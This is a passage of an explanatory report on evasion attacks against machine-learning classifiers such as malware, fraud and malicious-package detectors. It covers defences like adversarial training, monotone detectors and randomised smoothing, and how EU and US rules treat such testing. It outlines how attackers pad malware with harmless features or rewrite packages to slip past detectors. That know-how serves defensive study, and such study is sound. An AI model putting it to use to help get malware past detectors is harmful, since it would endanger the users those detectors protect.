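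Training on realistic adversarial examples, which are working apps, did not always give the best protection. A neural network that used DREBIN's features and trained on PK-Greedy, a realistic attack, gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack. Training instead on JSMA, which doesn't have to produce working apps, raised robust accuracy by 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. DREBIN has a very long list of features, and few of them appear in any one app, so training on one realistic attack can miss the features that another uses.

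Results were often better with RAMDA's features, a much shorter list of hand-picked permissions and sensitive functions, than with DREBIN's. Training on EvadeDroid with RAMDA's features protected neural networks and decision trees well against both realistic attacks. The same training raised a linear model's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 31.7% with RAMDA's features and by 0.5% with DREBIN's.

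Realistic examples had a clearer advantage on apps that nobody had altered. Bostani and colleagues measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *d* and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2*Pd* / (*P* + *d*)

| Linear model's F1 score on unaltered apps | DREBIN features | RAMDA features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Trained on PGD | 72.6% | 51.8% |
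| Trained on JSMA | 82.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained on PK-Greedy | 85.1% | 70.9% |

Bostani and colleagues suggest that training on impossible examples makes a model less accurate on ordinary apps, because it must also be robust to inputs that no real app could produce. A neural network can bend its decision boundary around such examples, and the networks' F1 scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original whichever attack was used in training.

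Realistic adversarial examples are slow to make. PGD and JSMA took less than a tenth of a second per example, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, which make realistic ones, took over 200 seconds. Working out in advance how each piece of added code would change the features cut this to about one second. Even then, a single pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could take around 15 hours.

The experiments also showed an exception to the rule that a white-box attack is the hardest test. Most networks trained on PGD resisted the white-box attack PK-Greedy better than they resisted EvadeDroid, which uses no knowledge of the model. The two attacks can make different changes to an app, and knowledge of the model doesn't always make up for a poorer choice of changes. Bostani and colleagues therefore recommend testing with both.

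Small changes in the attack settings can greatly change a classifier's measured robustness. A decision tree trained on PGD had a robust accuracy of 58.1% when the attacks could change 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. Some of that variation may be chance, but a tester who tried only one setting could have reported a figure as high as 58.1% or as low as 18.8% in good faith.

### Payments and software packages

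A fraudster can change the amount of a payment but can't directly change the features that a bank calculates from payments, such as how often a card has been used in the past day. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, built this constraint into a training method at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. Their attack alters only the raw fields, then recalculates the features that depend on them. If a card's spending in the past hour is 1,200 and the attack cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the hourly total becomes 1,150. Directly raising the day's count of payments from 5 to 12 would require seven other payments to move into that day, which would change other totals.

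Melo and colleagues replaced distance with a cost to the fraudster, based on interviews with fraud experts. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated faking a location at 4, changing the amount at up to 26, and switching to a different card at 49. The simulated fraudster could see the model's scores but not its parameters. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on ten weeks of online card payments and tested them on a later six weeks. The whole dataset contained about 34 million payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

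Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented drops of about 30% in the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models did much better. Without an attack, the adversarially trained models scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary model on the same measure.

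The mixture formula shows when that is worthwhile. Even if attacks did not reduce a hardened model's performance any further, it would become the better choice only once fraudsters used moderate attacks in about 13% to 23% of frauds. For the most aggressive attacks, the threshold would be about 4% to 7%. Melo and colleagues used the same kinds of change in training and testing, a limitation that also applies to FraudBench's results for this defence. They also acknowledge that real attackers can make only a limited number of attempts before the system blocks them.

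Adversarial training also did well in a test on malicious software packages. Attackers upload these to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, simulated an attacker who sees the detector's score and rewrites a package without changing what it does, for example by renaming functions or encoding web addresses. The detector was again a set of boosted trees, with a false positive rate of 1%:

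| Detection rate | Original packages | Rewritten packages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Montaruli and colleagues describe this as a 2.5-fold increase in robustness. The 2.5 refers to the gain, so the final rate is about 3.6 times the original. They ran the attack again from scratch against the hardened detector, which makes the result more convincing, but the attack used the same kinds of rewriting as the training.

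The benefit was much smaller on real packages uploaded to PyPI. Of the 122,398 releases uploaded over 80 days, 354 were malicious. The ordinary detector found 242 of these and the hardened one found 246, each with 1,210 false alarms. The hardened detector found six more of the packages disguised in the ways the simulated attacker used, but two fewer of the others. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages that the detectors found were disguised in these ways.

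Training on more attacks sometimes made detection worse. The best detector was trained on a fifth of the rewritten packages. When all of them were used, the detection rate on real uploads fell to 41.2%, compared with 68.4% for the ordinary detector.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Malware authors mostly evade detectors by adding material. Suppose that a detector gives each feature of an app a score and blocks the app if the total is above zero. One malicious feature scores +3. The attacker adds seven harmless features that score −0.5 each:

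sum = 3 + 7 × (−0.5) = −0.5

maximum = 3

Adding harmless features to a malicious app can get it past a detector that sums the feature scores, but a detector that uses only the highest score still blocks it, however many harmless features the attacker adds.

The second detector is *monotone*, meaning that adding features can never lower its score. If *S* is the set of features in an app and *o* is anything the attacker adds, then:

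*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves a more general version. The engineer first states which changes the attacker can make, then chooses features that those changes can never lower. A monotone classifier that uses these features is robust to those changes. For example, if the attacker can only add code, the engineer can use the number of suspicious commands in a program, but not their share of all commands, because added code can lower it. The paper also proves a converse, that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one by processing the features suitably.

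The drawback of monotone detectors is that they ignore evidence that a file is harmless. For example, a messaging app may need permission to send texts, and nothing else in the app can offset the suspicion this raises. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) described an early version for Windows programs, which lost about 13% of its detection rate.

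Herzog and colleagues reduce this loss with a detector called MalSets. A language model's text encoder first turns the name of each feature into a list of numbers, so the detector can use features that did not exist when it was trained. A small neural network then converts each feature into 200 values. For each of the 200, the detector keeps the highest value found anywhere in the app, then adds up these maxima using weights that are never negative.

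The restriction on the weights is essential. When Herzog and colleagues kept the maxima but allowed negative weights, a white-box attack got 96.5% of detected malware through. The attack could not erase signs of malice, but it could raise values that the model treated as signs of a harmless app. The guarantee also holds if the model adds up the values instead of taking the highest, because none of the values can be negative. That version also let no altered malware through, but its F1 score on unaltered apps was about two points lower.

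They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The test covered 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, and used apps from Google's store, about a tenth of them malicious. In each of five attacks, the attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table compares MalSets with the average for the detectors that were not monotone:

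| Attack | What the attacker knows | Malware evading other detectors | Malware evading MalSets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | Nothing about the detector | 62.3% | 0% |
| Random code that adds new features | The features | 82.8% | 0% |
| AdvDroidZero | The features and the score | 61.3% | 0% |
| EvadeDroid | The features and the score | 89.5% | 0% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | Everything | 96.4% | 0% |

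Attacks that only add features provably fail against this defence, so the zero success rates mainly confirm that the software meets the conditions of the proof. A sixth attack of this kind would also fail, whereas adversarial training offers no such guarantee against new attacks.

Performance on unaltered apps is less impressive. These are the F1 scores for four designs, each with and without the monotone restriction:

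| Design | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 13.1% |

MalSets did far better than the other monotone detectors, but it scored a fifth lower than its ordinary version and below the best earlier detector's 43.6%.

The ordinary version may even be the better choice where attacks are common. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the 400 apps that analysts labelled each month included some of these. The ordinary version learned from them and reached an F1 score of 36.7%, only slightly below MalSets' 38.4%. Its score fell to 30.3% when the attacker also made the apps look so clearly harmless that the monthly selection was unlikely to pick them. MalSets is therefore most attractive to an operator who expects many careful attacks or cannot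 get reliable labels quickly.

The guarantee covers only added features. An attacker who hides or removes a suspicious feature can still lower the score, and Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks. They also warn that monotone detectors remain vulnerable to poisoning, for example by someone who adds malicious-looking features to harmless training apps.

Microsoft already uses monotone models in its commercial Defender product. These models ignore digital signatures and other signs of a clean file, so an attacker can't use them to lower a file's score. Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that in one variant carried a valid signature from a trusted authority. Defender also uses several other kinds of model, which limits the damage if an attacker finds a way to remove a suspicious feature. Microsoft's example doesn't show how often the monotone models help.

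### Guarantees within a distance

*Randomised smoothing* gives a different kind of guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common answer. An attacker's small change to the image matters little compared with the noise, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ for each pixel, and the classifier flags a noisy copy with probability *p*, which is more than one half. The smoothed classifier will then flag every image within an L2 distance of:

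*r* = σ · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and the classifier flags 90% of the noisy copies, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28 and *r* is about 0.32.

This *certificate* holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model and uses any search method, so a better attack cannot overturn it later. The software estimates *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error. But if an attacker changed every pixel equally in an image with 10,000 pixels, the certificate would cover a change of only 0.0032 per pixel, less than one step on a scale of 0 to 255. It would not cover the attack on the linear classifier described earlier, which moved each pixel by 0.01, an L2 distance of 1. A certificate guarantees only that small changes won't alter the answer, which may still be wrong.

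For files, researchers delete parts or divide the file into pieces instead of adding noise. A detector might split a file into 100 pieces, classify each separately and take a majority vote. If 70 pieces look malicious and 30 look harmless, an attacker who can alter only 19 pieces cannot change the result, because the vote would still be at least 51 to 49 for malicious. But if the attacker can append 50 harmless pieces and the detector counts them, the vote becomes 80 to 70 for harmless.

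Herzog and colleagues point out that a smoothing certificate covers changes to a file's bytes only up to a fixed size. Tian, Kong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Density Boosts Everything* that detectors with such certificates may still fail against aggressive attacks like GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs. Such an attack can exceed the certified size without making the program any less harmful.

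Financial records have the same problem. A fraudster with several stolen cards can easily switch between them, but each switch changes many fields at once and resets the card's payment history. A certificate that covers small changes in every field would not cover that switch, but would cover records that could never exist, such as a loan whose instalment does not match its amount. The bank would give up some ordinary accuracy for protection it mostly doesn't need. A useful certificate would have to cover the changes a customer can really make, however large.

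### Defences that failed a harder test

PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detectors, had looked strong in earlier tests. Its accuracy stayed above 83% against 15 gradient-based attacks, even with no limit on how many features the attacker could change. Tian and colleagues describe it as training detectors to be provably robust to any norm-bounded attack.

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* presents an attack built for features that are either 0 or 1. The attack got 36.3% of malware past PAD-SMA, an adversarially trained defence, by changing fewer than 10 features. It got 89.8% past with up to 50 changes and 94.6% with no limit. With no limit, it also got 96.6% and 99.5% of malware past two other adversarially trained defences. Against four defences that add a second model to spot altered inputs, it succeeded every time with at most 20 changes.

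Rounding explains part of the difference from earlier tests. A gradient attack may raise a feature from 0 to 0.3, but an app either has a component or lacks it, so the software has to round the value. If it rounds to 0, the change disappears. One older attack succeeded against an undefended network only 49% of the time with a standard rounding method, but every time with a better one. Some defences had therefore seemed robust in earlier tests because the attack rounded poorly, much as gradient masking can mislead a tester. The new attack is white-box and alters lists of features instead of apps, so the 94.6% figure may overstate how often working malware would get through.

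Protection also transferred badly in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, where training against PGD did not help against altered programs, or the reverse. The full results add what each defence costs. The PGD attacker knows everything about the detector, which turns Windows programs into images, while the attacker who alters programs sees only its score. The table gives averages over five months and, except for training time, three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%:

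| Training | PGD success (budget 8/255) | Success of altered programs | Detection rate, unaltered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Altered programs, recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Altered programs, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

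A detector trained on small input changes generated by projected gradient descent (PGD) failed against larger ones. Training on large changes worked better but reduced detection on unaltered inputs by about 13 points.

The last row is a good example of a misleading success rate. That detector let through the smallest share of altered programs, but it would catch only about 30% of malware under that attack, compared with about 61% for the undefended one. The detector in the fourth row would catch about 66% and took far less time to train. (These are rough estimates, because the researchers attacked only malware that every version had detected.)

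The paper suggests running several detectors, each trained against a different attack, and blocking a file if any of them flags it. An attacker would then have to evade all of them. But two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files could together flag up to 2%, and nobody has tested whether the extra protection would justify the additional false alarms.

### Controls outside the model

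An operator can also **limit feedback**, which hampers attackers who search by trial and error, including those who use HopSkipJump, and doesn't require changing the classifier. The attacks on Android detectors suggest how much this helps. On average, adding random code evaded detection 62.3% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and 82.8% when the attacker knew which features it used. EvadeDroid, which also uses the score, reached 89.5%. Here, keeping the features secret would have helped more than hiding the score, but even an attacker who knew neither usually succeeded. The simulation stopped adding code as soon as an app evaded detection, so an attacker who had to guess when to stop might do somewhat worse.

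**Trusted capture** protects an input between the sensor and the classifier. The digital fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for medical images would reveal noise or a forged tumour added after the scan. It would not stop a doctor from photographing a mole at an angle chosen to sway the classifier, or an impostor from holding a mask up to a camera, because in both cases the file is what the camera recorded. They recommended the fingerprint as a policy and did not test it as a defence. For identity checks, laboratories test products against images that bypass the camera.

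A **second check** is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. For example, after a static model examines a program's contents, a sandbox can observe what the program does when it runs. People can also catch errors if they can see what is wrong, but the radiologists looking for forged mammograms often could not.

People can review flagged packages only if there are few enough false alarms. PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it raised too many. Montaruli and colleagues then tested their hardened detector on 37 days of later uploads. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised 2.2 false alarms, which a reviewer could check in minutes. At 1%, it would have found about 4.9 a day but raised 21 false alarms. A company that monitored only the 1,596 packages it used could tolerate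 a rate of 10%, which produced 1.2 false alarms a day. These figures come from ordinary uploads, so they don't measure how many attacks designed to evade the detector a reviewer would see.

**Fast updates** limit how long a successful attack keeps working. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how Defender automatically runs suspicious files in a sandbox and gives the results to its models. When the Bad Rabbit ransomware began spreading on October 24, 2017, Defender protected customers within 14 minutes. This was a response to new malware and did not test the models against someone deliberately trying to evade them.

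Newer training data can help more than training on simulated attacks. On the later PyPI uploads, adversarial training alone raised the detection rate from 68.1% to 70.8%. Adding the 80 days of earlier uploads to the training data raised it to 83.3%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

Retraining does not protect every model. When Herzog and colleagues included altered apps among the monthly labels, the white-box attack's success rate against the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, but DREBIN, a simple linear model, still missed every altered app. Updating a model after an attack is also too late when one missed item can do lasting harm. The makers of DNA-screening software, for example, needed their patch before anyone placed a dangerous order.

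## Do laws and standards require testing against an adversary?

None of the main rules for medical and financial classifiers in the EU or the US clearly requires a company to attack its own model with inputs chosen to evade it. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it names adversarial examples, but that part does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US regulators recommend general security tests for medical devices and ordinary accuracy tests for bank models.

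### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". Article 15 sets three of those duties, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page:

- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions. This is the ordinary test.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, such as a badly focused scan. A backup system can count towards this.
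- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to change its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoning and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act can confuse engineers because it deals with evasion under cybersecurity rather than robustness. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental and deliberate changes, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

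Article 15 requires measures against evasion but does not specify an attack to test against, an attack budget or a minimum detection rate. FGSM and PGD can give very different scores for the same classifier, and a company could not tell from Article 15 which score to use. The words "where appropriate" also let a provider argue that it needs no such measures because nobody has a reason to attack its system.

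The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also leave a gap. The person most likely to fool an insurer's image classifier is a doctor the insurer has invited to submit images. A court might decide that such a doctor is not an unauthorised third party, although the later sentence about adversarial examples does not repeat the phrase.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty, but those standards are late. In their 2025 analysis, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions and wanted to help standards writers correct them.

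The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will give some companies another way to comply. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and a high-risk AI system that meets them can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, repeats this existing rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. How much evasion testing this involves will depend on how seriously the manufacturer treats attacks on the model in its security assessment.

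### Which screening systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act) or because its use is on a list (Annex III). The main screening systems fall out as follows:

| Screening system | Position under the AI Act | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment under medical device law | High-risk (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
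| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote identification of people by their faces | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Confirming that someone is who they claim to be | Excluded from the biometric category | – |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the credit category | – |
| Airport baggage screening | Left to aviation security law | – |
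| Malware filters, spam filters and DNA order screening | Not on the list | – |

The Act therefore covers mammography classifiers, which few people have a reason to fool, but not fraud detectors, which criminals try to fool every day. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses by how badly an error could hurt someone's health, safety or rights, not by how likely an attack was. Banks also already have a reason to test their fraud filters, because they lose money when the filters fail. Companies that screen DNA orders lack the same incentive, because most of the harm from a missed order would fall on other people.

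According to the 2026 amendment, laws for sectors such as aviation will eventually include requirements corresponding to those in the AI Act.

Article 15 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. A few days before that deadline, the European Union postponed it to the dates in the table because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15.

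Even after the deadline, many older systems will be exempt. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the date, it can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage companies from updating old classifiers, even those that need frequent updates to keep up with attackers. It isn't clear whether retraining on new data would count as a significant change.

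The Commission might also narrow this duty for medical software before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

### Medical devices in the United States

US law requires makers of internet-connected "cyber devices" to provide a reasonable assurance that their products are secure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to show this in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). It issued this guidance on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from June 2025. The guidance is not binding, and a company can use another method that satisfies the law.

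The FDA recommends several kinds of security test. Two matter most here:

- **Fuzz testing** feeds malformed or unexpected inputs to the software to see whether it crashes or misbehaves.
- **Penetration testing** asks skilled people to find and exploit weaknesses. The company should report who they were, how independent they were, how long they had and what they tried.

Fuzz testing is a poor substitute for an evasion test because a chest X-ray altered by PGD is still a valid file. The software opens it normally and then gives the wrong diagnosis. A penetration test could include attacks on the classifier, but only if the company puts the classifier within its scope. Otherwise, testers might try to break into the hospital network without ever submitting an altered scan.

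The FDA guidance warns that a fault a company may reasonably leave alone in ordinary software testing, because it rarely occurs, may need fixing in security testing because somebody could exploit it. The guidance also suggests repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as once a year.

A second document, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, lists "model evasion" among the risks and describes attackers who craft or modify inputs to cause a wrong classification. The FDA says companies should explain why their security testing is suitable for the risks to their model, but the only tests on its minimum list are again fuzz testing and penetration testing.

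To counter evasion attacks, the FDA suggests that companies consider adversarial training and strict checks that inputs look as expected. It warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate and asks companies to explain how they handled this. It doesn't specify which attacks to train against, though protection against one attack often fails against another. Input checks would stop a corrupted file but probably not a scan in which each pixel's brightness had changed by one or two levels.

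The draft sets stricter expectations for ordinary accuracy. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and companies should report results by sex, age, race, site and equipment. They should also test reasonably foreseeable changes in the input where the risk justifies it. These tests would catch a model that works only on one brand of scanner, but they would not measure how a model performs when someone deliberately chooses a scan to mislead it.

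The draft is labelled "Not for Implementation", so companies cannot treat even these recommendations as settled. In October 2026, the FDA listed finalising it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Bank models

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and AI classifiers, including typical fraud and credit models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

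The guidance recommends that a bank test a model on data not used to train it, including data from a later period, and compare the model's outputs with what happened. It also recommends continued monitoring in case customers, products or markets change. Its account of testing and validation does not mention people who choose inputs to get past the model.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can still reveal an attack, though only afterwards. The bank would see its fraud model's detection rate fall when customers reported the missed frauds, but by then it would have lost the money. It would also have to work out whether an attack or ordinary drift had caused the fall.

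The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts with enough authority to force changes should criticise the model. These experts could choose to test it with adversarial attacks. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, withdrew a 1997 document on credit scoring. The OCC added that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so more specific advice may follow.

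European banks face a stricter testing rule under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms to test the security of their computer systems. Authorities also select some of the more important firms to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, usually at least once every three years. In these tests, a team imitates the methods of real attackers against the firm's live systems.

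This is a compulsory adversarial test, but it targets the firm's critical functions as a whole, so a team could satisfy the rule by breaking into a payment server without trying to fool the fraud model. Article 15 will also apply to a European bank's credit scoring model, but not to its fraud model.

### A vocabulary without a pass mark

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, applies to every field, but it is only guidance, and NIST has no power to punish companies that ignore it. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers both classifiers and generative AI, and describes known defences and their limits.

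The taxonomy is useful for writing a precise requirement. A hospital could require by contract that a classifier keep a detection rate of 80%, at a false positive rate of 5%, under black-box evasion with 1,000 queries. The taxonomy would help both sides agree on what "black-box" and "evasion" mean, but the hospital would have to choose the numbers. A vendor that advertises its product as "aligned with" the taxonomy has not necessarily tested the product against any attacks.

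The biometric standards described earlier go further, since above the lowest level of CEN's specification a laboratory must actually attack the product.

### Should the tests be compulsory?

EU lawmakers come closest to making an official case for compulsory testing. In the 2026 amendment, they argue that AI brings specific risks, including poor robustness and vulnerability to attack, and that the AI Act's requirements complement existing product laws. Voluntary practice also seems to fall short. If the specialists whose papers Arp and colleagues reviewed often left out the attacker, a hospital buying software can hardly assume that the vendor has done better.

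The most common objection to requiring these tests is cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber is commenting on generative AI devices, not evasion tests in particular, and it acknowledges that rules could be badly calibrated in either direction. Raff and colleagues make a more specific case for trying cheaper controls first.

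However, Eniolade's audits by AI agents showed that running a standard attack is cheap. The expensive parts are designing an attack for a particular defence, making altered objects that could really exist, and fixing what the test finds. The EU's delay also suggests that vague requirements raise costs, because lawmakers blamed part of the unexpectedly heavy burden on missing standards. A company with a clear test to run may spend less than one that has to guess what "appropriate" means.

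Matching the test to the risk would reduce the cost further. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting robustness and cybersecurity measures to different risk scenarios. The Chamber supports judging devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. For evasion, regulators would also need to ask who would gain from a wrong answer. Otherwise, they could require the same attack tests for a mammography model as for a classifier that approves insurance payments.

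**Fixed tests become outdated as attackers adapt.** RobustBench and ISO/IEC both acknowledge versions of this problem in their own fields. A law that named PGD with a budget of 8/255 would encourage companies to train against that attack alone, and would do nothing for a fraud model. This is a good argument against writing a specific attack into law, but a weaker one against requiring tests. A regulator could instead require a written threat model, an adaptive attack by an independent team and a new test after major changes. It could also keep adding new attacks, as NIST does in its morph evaluation.

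Disclosing test results is most worrying where one successful attack could do great harm, as with the DNA variants in Wittmann and colleagues' restricted data, but a regulator can require a test without publishing the result. The FDA asks device makers to send it the original reports of outside security testers, while its draft guidance on AI devices lets companies leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. A regulator for DNA screening could likewise collect each tool's detection rate in private and give the company time to fix a weak tool before publishing anything.
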